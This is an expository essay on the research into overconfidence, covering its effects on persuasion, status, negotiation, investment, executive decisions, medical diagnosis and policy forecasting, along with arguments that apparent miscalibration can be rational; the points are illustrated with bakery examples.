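The experiment is good evidence that people inflate their beliefs when they have something to sell, and that higher confidence helps them sell it. It is weaker evidence that they need to believe what they say, because it compared more confident people with less confident ones, not sincere people with practised performers who knew the truth. Persuaders also gain by making listeners more likely to choose the wrong person. And if a baker still believes her own sales pitch when she plans her finances, it will harm her too.

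### Confidence and status

Overconfident people may also gain influence without trying to persuade anyone. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies of whether overconfidence raises people's standing with others. In one, 242 business students marked the items they recognised on a list of historical figures, events, books and poems, some of which were invented, such as "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo". Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented items had higher status in their project groups at the end of the term.

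By itself, this could mean that high status makes people claim to know things. But the first three studies, which used both experiments and naturally formed groups, found that overconfidence led to higher status in short-lived and longer-lasting groups. In a fourth, which examined how this happens, overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer, offered more answers and seemed relaxed, and their colleagues took this as a sign of ability. In the last two studies, people who wanted status more were more overconfident, including some whose desire for it the researchers had increased.

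The person who gains status in this way loses little, at least at first. The harm falls on more competent colleagues, because the group listens to them less, and on the whole group if it follows bad advice. The results don't show that an inflated belief is necessary to gain status. A baker can speak up, offer answers and look relaxed while knowing her limits, which is what Galef means by social confidence.

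### Bargaining over a joint prize

In a negotiation, a confident person can win a bigger share of the money but also leave less to share. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, measured both effects with 298 students in France, pairing those with similar scores on a short quiz. The two students in each pair then separately answered 30 general knowledge questions to earn a joint prize, without learning who had contributed more.

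Every student then got a private hint about whether they had done better than their partner. The hint was right 75% of the time, so students who had performed equally well could get different hints and end up with different levels of confidence. Each pair had to split the prize 70/30. If both claimed the larger share, they could argue in an online chat for three minutes. After that, the prize shrank steadily to nothing over 30 seconds unless one of them gave in.

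Of the 149 pairs, 6% agreed at once, 36% agreed during the chat, 43% agreed while the prize was shrinking, and 15% never agreed and got nothing. The table shows the average results as percentages of the original prize.

| Private hints | What each student received | Share of the prize lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 27% and 27% | 46% |
| One good, one bad | 44% (good) and 36% (bad) | 20% |
| Both bad | 39% and 39% | 22% |

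When a student's partner had a bad hint, having a good hint raised the student's share of the prize from 39% to 44%. It lowered the partner's share from 39% to 36%, so more than half of the confident student's gain came at the partner's expense. When the partner had a good hint, being confident as well lowered the student's share from 36% to 27% and the partner's from 44% to 27%.

Soldà and colleagues confirmed with a statistical analysis that confidence itself caused these differences. For every ten percentage points added to a pair's combined confidence, the pair lost about four more percentage points of the prize. The effect was similar among pairs that reached an agreement, so the losses came from delay as well as from failure to agree.

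The researchers argue that confidence survives because people often care more about doing better than others than about how much they get. A confident student always did better in relative terms. Against a confident partner, matching that confidence raised a student's share of what was left from 45% to 50%, but what was left fell from four-fifths of the prize to a little more than half, so the student got less money. A baker negotiating with her landlord over repairs has suppliers to pay, so the amount she gets matters more than whether she did as well as he did.

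The experiment forced students into an unequal split and penalized delay, which probably increased the damage. Their confidence was also mostly reasonable, because a hint that is right 75% of the time is good evidence. The results therefore show the effect of confidence on both sides, whether or not the evidence supports it. Unsupported confidence might do more harm, because a negotiator who has it is more likely to face someone with good reason to stand firm.

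### What happens when people find out

A person who gains trust by seeming surer than she should be might lose it when others discover her overconfidence. In the groups that Anderson and colleagues studied, people often could not tell how able the other members were. Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore therefore ran three studies, reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), in which group members did find out. The members still viewed overconfident people positively, and any status those people lost was less than what they had gained.

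Studies of witnesses found the opposite. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues had people judge witnesses who were sure or unsure about a detail that turned out to be wrong. The mistake damaged the confident witness's credibility more, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more believable.

This is a sensible reaction. Suppose a baker's assistant says she is certain she locked the back door and fairly sure she turned off the oven. If the door turns out to be open, the baker should doubt the next thing the assistant is certain of. If the oven turns out to be on, the baker can still rely on what the assistant says about the door, because she had warned that she was less sure about the oven.

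A later series of experiments helps explain why the two sets of studies disagree. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and four colleagues, including Moore and Anderson, showed participants possible advisers or collaborators who were either overconfident or cautious. Some expressed their confidence in words and others through tone and manner. Participants preferred the overconfident people until they learned how well each had performed. Then they thought less of those who had made overconfident statements than of the cautious ones, but still preferred those who had shown confidence only through tone and manner. A confident manner lost its advantage when it was clearly tied to a claim that people could check.

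A baker who promises a lender that she will sell 300 loaves a day risks her reputation if she sells 140. If she gives no figure and just seems capable and at ease, the lender has no broken promise to hold against her. People who convey overconfidence through their manner may therefore continue to mislead others after their results are known.

Whether overconfidence is exposed also depends on whether anybody checks. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that participants who could see how accurate advisers had been gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, participants followed confident advisers, accurate or not. They were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded sure, which made bad advisers less likely to be found out if they were confident.

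Someone who deals with the same adviser repeatedly can judge his accuracy from experience and doesn't need to buy a record of it. Suppose an oven repairer says he is 95% sure that each repair will last a year, but only 70% of them do. If a baker hires him once, she will probably be satisfied. If she hires him ten times, she should expect about three failures, and the chance of three or more would be only about 1% if his figure were right. False certainty is therefore safest for advisers who rarely see the same client twice, though it harms their clients.

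### Whether people punish honest uncertainty

Even an adviser who would rather be accurate may worry that admitting doubt will drive people away. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

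Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain than the one who claimed certainty.

Advisers therefore seem to benefit from delivering their advice confidently, but not from pretending the outcome is certain. The baker would probably do better to tell a lender "I put our chances at 30%, and here are the figures behind that" than "I'm not sure it will work". The lender might still refuse, but he would be refusing because of the odds, and she could get the money only by misleading him about them.

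### How a group can gain from one person's mistake

Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argue in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) that overconfident people can help others by acting on what they know instead of copying everyone else.

Suppose bakers decide one after another whether to open in a new district, which is equally likely to be good or bad for business. Each forms a private impression, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier bakers decided but not why. If the first two open because the district looked good to them, the third should open even if it looks bad to her, because two good impressions outweigh one bad one. Everyone after her should open for the same reason. Since these later bakers would open whatever their own impressions were, no one can learn anything about the district from their choices. Even if 50 bakers open there, the chance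 that it is good remains about 84.5%, as it was after the first two.

Now suppose the next three bakers are so sure of their own judgment that they ignore what the others have done, and everyone knows it. Each is right only 70% of the time, when she could have been right 84.5% of the time by following the crowd. But later bakers can infer three more impressions from their choices. If all three stay away, later bakers can see that three bad impressions outweigh two good ones, and stay away too. On average, the extra impressions raise a later baker's chance of choosing correctly from 84.5% to about 87.5%.

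The three overconfident bakers each lose 14.5 percentage points in their chance of choosing correctly, and every later baker gains about three. If at least 15 more bakers follow, the group makes more correct choices overall. Bernardo and Welch similarly conclude that the best proportion of overconfident people depends on the size of the group. Too many would be wasteful, because each extra one makes avoidable mistakes and adds less to what the others know.

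The overconfident bakers do worse than their neighbours, so individual success can't explain why such people persist. Bernardo and Welch's explanation works only if groups with some overconfident members do better than groups without them. A trade association could also get the same information without anyone being wrong about her own judgment, by asking the first few bakers what they thought of the district, provided they had no reason to lie to competitors.

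### When a firm prefers an overconfident manager

Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks why a firm might knowingly hire someone overconfident. In his model, a manager makes a decision using information that the firm can't see, and their goals differ slightly. He models overconfidence as overprecision. An overprecise manager agrees with the firm about how often each situation arises and each kind of signal appears, but believes the signals are more informative than they are.

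Suppose the owner of a chain lets a manager decide how many loaves to bake each day. Demand is equally likely to be 100 or 200, and the manager's forecast is right 75% of the time. After a forecast of high demand, the owner wants him to bake the average number he should expect to sell:

0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175.

After a forecast of low demand, she wants 125.

But the manager dislikes changing the schedule. He would rather move only halfway from the usual 150, to 175 when demand is really 200 and to 125 when it is really 100. If he is well calibrated and the forecast is high, he allows for the chance that it is wrong and bakes

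0.75 × 175 + 0.25 × 125 = 162.5.

This is fewer than the owner wants. If he wrongly thinks his forecasts are always right, he bakes 175, the number she wants, because his overconfidence cancels out his reluctance to change.

The owner would want a different manager if they disagreed in a different way. If the manager liked to overreact, and wanted 225 loaves when demand was high and 75 when it was low, he would bake 187.5 after a high forecast if he were calibrated. The owner would then do best with an underconfident manager, who thought his forecasts were right only two-thirds of the time and would bake 175. If the manager wanted 20 more loaves than the owner whatever the demand, changing his confidence would not help. Espitia proves that a well-calibrated employee is best if and only if the expected disagreement stays the same whatever the employee observes.

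An owner who would need a very underconfident manager can more simply make the decision herself. She loses the manager's information, but he would hardly have used it anyway. She can't replace an overconfident manager this way, because only someone who sees the information can respond to it strongly. This may be one reason firms hire overconfident people more often than underconfident ones.

Espitia's argument is theoretical and leaves out much of what makes hiring difficult. Real applicants differ in skill and motives as well as confidence, and an owner may not know how much a candidate trusts his own forecasts. A manager who is certain about tomorrow's demand may also be certain that he needs no spare flour, a decision on which he and the owner might otherwise have agreed. In the baking decision, though, the owner gains from the manager's overconfidence, and the manager is worse off because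 he changes the schedule more than he would if he knew how often his forecasts were wrong.

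## What overconfidence costs in investment, business, medicine and public policy

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, researchers at Duke University asked senior finance executives at American companies to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. Each executive gave a best guess, a low figure that the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have landed between the low and high figures about 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 13,346 of these forecasts and found that it did so only 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, the share was only 59%.

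The executives' forecasts were about right on average, but their ranges were too narrow, a mistake called overprecision. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added later surveys and found that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. The ranges were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, whereas a range covering the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 would be 40.6 points wide.

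The executives' ranges were narrow enough to explain the misses. Annual returns over the period had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, which is roughly how far a typical year's return was from the average. If returns followed a bell curve, a 14.3-point range centred on the average would have contained about 32% of them. The executives' ranges contained 31.5% of returns across all the surveys.

Thousands of forecasts about the same few years are not independent tests, because one event can make many of them wrong. All 280 executives who answered the survey in early 2008 missed because of the same crash. But anyone could look up the market's history, and only 3.5% of the forecast ranges were as wide as that history suggested.

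This could hurt a company that would break the terms of a loan if the market fell by more than 10% in a year. Someone with the executives' average forecast and average range would put the chance of such a fall at about 0.3%, but based on the actual spread of returns it is about 19%.

Executives who gave narrow ranges when forecasting the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, and investment rose in the years after such an executive arrived. Ben-David and colleagues say they cannot conclude that the executives' overprecision caused this. A company that plans to expand may prefer a confident finance chief.

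### Crowded markets, acquisitions and frequent trading

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence draws people into crowded markets in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, members of a small group decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In a market with room for four, the group as a whole broke even if nine people entered and lost $20 if eleven did.

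In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others scores on a quiz or a set of puzzles did. People entered more often when skill mattered, especially if they had volunteered knowing that it would. Groups of these volunteers usually made money in the chance rounds and lost it in the skill rounds. Many of them correctly expected many others to enter and entered anyway. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good at quizzes.

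For *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied data from 1980 to 1994 on 394 large American companies. They inferred how confident chief executives were from what the executives did with their stock options. A chief executive's job and wealth already depend heavily on one company, so it is usually prudent to cash in profitable options early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they held very profitable options until the last year before expiry.

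Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than other chief executives. If another chief executive had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15.5% chance. When a company announced a bid, its shares lost 0.90% on average if its chief executive was overconfident and 0.12% if not. For a company worth $5 billion, those losses are $45 million and $6 million.

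In earlier work, Malmendier and Tate had found that executives who held on to their options did not generally gain by it, which counts against the possibility that they held them because they knew something good about the company. A fall in the share price reflects only investors' first judgement of a deal, which may prove wrong.

For *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 in the accounts of the most active traders. Active and inactive households earned similar returns before trading costs, so the active ones did worse mostly because of those costs.

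In *Boys Will Be Boys* (2001), Barber and Odean compared men with women, because earlier research had found men more overconfident about finance. Men traded 45% more, and trading reduced their returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. The study didn't measure anyone's confidence, though, and some people trade because they enjoy it. *Sensation Seeking, Overconfidence, and Trading Activity* (2009), by Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju, used a more direct measure of overconfidence, taken from the psychological tests the Finnish army gives its conscripts. Men whose results suggested overconfidence did trade more, but so did people with more speeding tickets, which the study treated as a sign of sensation seeking.

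### What overconfident executives do well

Two studies using the same kind of stock-option evidence found a benefit. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011), Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe counted companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. The count rose by roughly 25% to 35% after an overconfident chief executive arrived, and by more in competitive industries. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found that companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research between 1993 and 2003 and got more patents for the money. This was true only in innovative industries. The companies' share prices also fluctuated more.

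The same overconfidence could produce both good research and bad acquisitions. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and will bring in $100 million if it works. Shareholders should want it if its chance of working is above 10%. But a chief executive who would personally gain $2 million from success and lose $1 million from failure should want it only if the chance is above one-third.

If the project's real chance of success is 20%, an executive who estimates it correctly turns the project down, while one who estimates it at 40% goes ahead. The shareholders then gain $10 million on average, and she loses $400,000. But suppose she also sees a 40% chance of success in an acquisition with the same cost and payoff, when the real chance is 5%. She goes ahead again, and the shareholders lose $5 million on average. The board could get the research without the acquisition by changing how it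 pays her and leaving her judgement alone.

### Judging by the survivors

People judging whether certainty helps often look only at those who succeeded or only at those who failed. Suppose 500 bakers who are certain of success expand quickly, and 500 cautious bakers do not. Ten years later, their businesses have ended up as follows.

| Result | Certain bakers | Cautious bakers | Gain or loss for each |
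|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a chain | 50 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Owns one shop | 150 | 340 | $100,000 |
| Closed | 300 | 150 | −$100,000 |

A journalist who interviews the 60 owners of chains will find that 50 were certain from the start, and a lawyer who handles the 450 closures will find that 300 of those owners were too. Neither has counted all the owners, so the journalist may conclude that certainty leads to success and the lawyer that it ruins people.

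Studying every bakery that is still open doesn't help much. In the open bakeries, bakers who were certain have made an average of $200,000 and cautious ones about $111,000. When closed shops are included, the averages fall to $20,000 for the certain bakers and $48,000 for the cautious ones. Certainty would pay better on average only if a chain were worth more than $850,000.

Promotion has a similar effect inside companies. Ben-David and colleagues describe an argument by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor that overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more careful managers end up in the middle. A study of chief executives therefore includes the bold managers whose gambles succeeded and leaves out most of those whose gambles failed. Galasso and Simcoe partly avoided such problems by comparing the same company under different chief executives. But a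 board might hire a bold executive when it has already decided to spend more on research, in which case the patents might have come anyway.

### Doctors who are sure of the wrong diagnosis

In *Should We Confirm Our Clinical Diagnostic Certainty by Autopsies?* (2001), Matej Podbregar and colleagues compared doctors' diagnoses with autopsies of 126 patients who had died in intensive care. When doctors had been completely certain, the autopsy contradicted them in about 40% of cases, roughly as often as when they had been less sure.

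The 40% figure doesn't measure how often doctors are wrong when they are certain, because patients with a correct diagnosis are more likely to survive. Suppose doctors are certain about 1,000 patients and right about 900 of them. If 10% of the correctly diagnosed patients die, and 60% of the misdiagnosed ones, there will be 150 deaths, 60 of them among the misdiagnosed. Autopsies would then find mistakes in 40% of the deaths, although the doctors were wrong about only 10% of the patients.

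Ashley Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every doctor the same cases. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), 118 doctors diagnosed two easier and two harder cases from written descriptions. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones.

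More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so their confidence could harm a real patient. The researchers had chosen two cases that almost everyone would misdiagnose, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was probably much larger than it is in ordinary practice. But doctors may most need to notice that a case is hard when the patient has an unusual disease.

### Exact predictions from weak assumptions

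Experts on public policy can also sound certain when the evidence is poor. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) criticises economists and other researchers for publishing exact figures that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. In March 2017, for example, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws, predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The figure depended on how states, insurers, employers and patients would react. The office said its estimate was uncertain but not how uncertain. The economist Alan Auerbach once wrote that, for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest forecaster could often report half or twice the published number. For the health care bill, that would mean anything from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

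Researchers sometimes publish exact figures that contradict each other. In the 1990s, one American study concluded that treating drug users was a far better way to reduce cocaine consumption than attacking the supply. Another found that intercepting drugs near their source was at least as effective as treatment. Each side in the funding debate had a study to cite, but a committee of the National Research Council found neither study a persuasive basis for policy.

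False precision can also affect one person's treatment. An online tool from the National Cancer Institute estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, and one set of guidelines recommends preventive treatment, not just routine screening, if her five-year risk is above 1.7%. The tool gives a single figure without the margin of error from the underlying research. A woman who sees 1.8% might decide differently if she knew that the evidence was consistent with anything from, say, 1.2% to 2.7%.

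Manski worries that people who think they know the answer will not pay for research or spread their risks. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on cocaine control and two studies that disagree. If the first is right, spending it all on treatment would produce 100 units of benefit and spending it all on interception would produce 20. If the second is right, treatment would produce 40 and interception 80. A government that trusted the first study completely would spend everything on treatment, and could end up 40 units short of the best possible result. One that trusted the second completely would spend everything on interception, and could end up 80 short. A government that put two-thirds into treatment and the rest into interception would be about 27 units short whichever study was right, and would also see both programmes at work.

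Researchers who give exact figures often say that their audience can't cope with anything else, but Manski finds little support for this in psychology. According to one story, President Lyndon Johnson did reject a range from an economist, saying, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Some people find uncertainty very hard to bear, but the anxiety disorder associated with this affects only about 3% to 7% of people at some point in their lives. Gaertig and Simmons's experiments also found that people did not mark advisers down for giving ranges.

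Another reason for certainty is that it simplifies decisions. Manski accepts this reason in some cases and works out which ones. Suppose results range from 0 to 1, and a decision-maker is 95% sure of her main assumption. If the assumption is true, her best option yields 0.9 and the next best 0.8. If it is false, the first option could yield as little as 0 and the second as much as 1. The first is therefore worth at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the second at most 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.81, so she can safely ignore the remaining doubt. If she is only 80% sure, the first is worth at least 0.72 and the second at most 0.84, so a fuller calculation could gain her up to 0.12. It is worth doing unless the effort outweighs that possible gain.

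Exact figures can also help people coordinate. Congress can't divide its seats among the states using a range for each state's population, so it needs one number for each state that everybody accepts. Manski agrees, but argues that the officials who produce these numbers can still publish their margins of error. Everyone can then use the figures as shared premises without believing they are exactly right, which is what Cohen meant by acceptance.

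Much of what Manski criticises may not be overconfidence, because the budget office's staff know that their predictions are fragile. Readers who see only the number are the most likely to believe it too strongly.

### Whether being wrong means being unreasonable

Overconfidence here means a gap between a person's confidence and her evidence. Researchers can't usually see her evidence, so they measure the gap between her confidence and what happened. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that one gap can exist without the other.

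In one of Dorst's examples, an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. A sensible person is 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But either all ten tosses will land heads or none will, so she is certain to look badly calibrated.

Misleading evidence can also make people who reason correctly look overconfident. Suppose two-thirds of the copies of a trade handbook are 95% accurate, and the rest, from a botched printing, are only 50% accurate. A baker who can't tell which copy she has should be 80% confident in each claim. If she has a bad copy, she will be right only half the time and look 30 percentage points overconfident. If she has a good copy, she will look 15 points underconfident. These errors cancel out across all the bakers, so misleading evidence can explain overconfidence in particular groups or on particular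 subjects better than overconfidence that appears almost everywhere.

Dorst also ran an experiment in which 200 Americans judged which of two large cities had more people. Their confidence averaged 79.8%, and 68.0% of their answers were right. On the harder questions, which fewer than three-quarters of people got right, they averaged 75.1% confidence and got 45.2% right. On the easier ones, they averaged 84.7% confidence and got 92.1% right. Many psychologists have taken this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, as a sign of bias.

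Some apparent overconfidence arises because researchers sort questions into hard and easy after seeing the answers, while the people taking the test couldn't know which questions most of them would get wrong. Dorst simulated a test-taker whose confidence was always exactly right for her evidence. On tests where she got 60% of the answers right, her average confidence was 72.7%, and on tests where she got 90% right, it was 77%. She looked overconfident on the first set and underconfident on the second because of luck.

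Real people's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right than this ideal test-taker's. Dorst concludes that they fell well short of perfect rationality if the simulation was a good model of the test. The simulation came closer to their results when Dorst added random errors in confidence, and also when some people's evidence was misleading about the whole subject, but Dorst thought of applying the second version only after seeing the data. Random errors cost money even without a general bias. A baker who is far too confident on Mondays and far too doubtful on Tuesdays will make bad decisions on both days.

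The same argument applies to ranges. Someone who is 90% sure of a range is typically 95% sure that the answer is above the bottom and 95% sure that it is below the top. On a hard test, Dorst suggests, perhaps only 75% of such claims will be true even if she is reasonable. An answer can't be both too low and too high, so the two 25% error rates add up and her ranges would miss half the time. That could excuse many people who misjudge the length of the Amazon, but it is a weaker excuse for the finance executives, who could look up past returns and see each year how their last forecast had turned out.

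### Hard tasks, easy tasks and bets on oneself

Moore and Healy explained that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but underrate themselves against others, and do the reverse on easy tasks. A study's results therefore depend on how hard the quiz is and whether it asks about scores or ranks. In *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2007), Don Moore and Daylian Cain reported that difficulty had the same effect on how people ranked themselves in a market game. People entered too often when the contest was easy and too rarely when it was hard. Excess entry may therefore be a bigger problem in trades that look easy, such as running a café.

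In 2005, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini tested how a task's difficulty affects the way people rank themselves against others. Participants chose between two ways to win a bonus: scoring in the top half of their group on a vocabulary test, or rolling a die with a 50% chance of winning. Anyone who expected to score better than most should have chosen the test, but only 39% did when the test was hard and the money was real.

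Protte repeated this part of the experiment online in 2024 and got the opposite result. The two main groups had 182 people in total, and 74.4% of one and 71.7% of the other chose the test. The groups were offered slightly different lotteries, in case the original lottery had attracted people for reasons unrelated to confidence, but the change made no clear difference.

The replication doesn't show that people overrate themselves on hard tasks, probably because its task wasn't hard enough. Protte replaced the vocabulary test with word analogies so that people couldn't look up the answers. Participants solved 12.8 out of 20 on average, compared with about 7 on the original study's hard test and 16 on its easy one. The original finding may still hold for harder tests, but it is now less certain.

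Protte's participants also explained their choices, and their answers suggest that a bet on oneself is a poor measure of confidence. Only about a third gave confidence, or a lack of it, as their reason. Of those who chose the test, 26% thought that rewarding performance was fair, and 17% wanted the result to depend on them rather than on luck. Among participants who expected to do no better than average, 40.8% still chose the test. Some of Camerer and Lovallo's extra entrants may have preferred to bet on their own skill, and some bakers who expect to lose money may open shops anyway because they want to work for themselves.

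### Confidence and learning from mistakes

The finance executives were slow to correct their overprecision. Boutros and colleagues followed individuals who answered the survey repeatedly and found that executives whose range had missed widened the next one by only about 2 percentage points, on a range of 12.3. At that rate, a typical executive would need about 14 misses to reach the width that history suggests. The adjustments also shrank with each miss, from 3 points after the first to none by the ninth.

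The executives with the poorest initial calibration learned the least from their mistakes. After a miss, they widened their ranges by 3.2%, compared with 23.7% for those with the best. Boutros and colleagues show that this is roughly what Bayesian updating predicts. Someone who firmly believes that the market is calm will treat a wild year as an exception. Her response to each new year may be reasonable given her initial belief, but she held that belief with far too much certainty.

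Confidence can also slow learning when Bayesian updating implies it should not. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed 118 students grids of 100 black and white squares, in which white squares stood for successful projects. The students saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. The computer then picked one square at random, and the students estimated the chance that it was white. A test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time then reported the square's colour, and the students estimated the chance again.

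In theory, it shouldn't matter how sure a student is about the number of white squares, as long as her average estimate is the same. Suppose one student has counted exactly 50, while another thinks 30 and 70 are equally likely. Both put the chance of white at 50%. If a test that is right 80% of the time then gives a result of white, both should raise that chance to 80%. The result also makes 70 white squares more likely than 30 for the second student, and she reaches 80% once she takes this into account.

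Students who had looked for longer were more confident in their first estimates and adjusted them too little after the test. All of them saw the quick grids first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. Their extra confidence was justified, because they had had time to count. A baker could make the same mistake if she checked the records, became sure that exactly 30% of new bakeries succeed, and then paid less attention to how her own market stall was doing. Being sure of the overall rate gives her no reason to do that.
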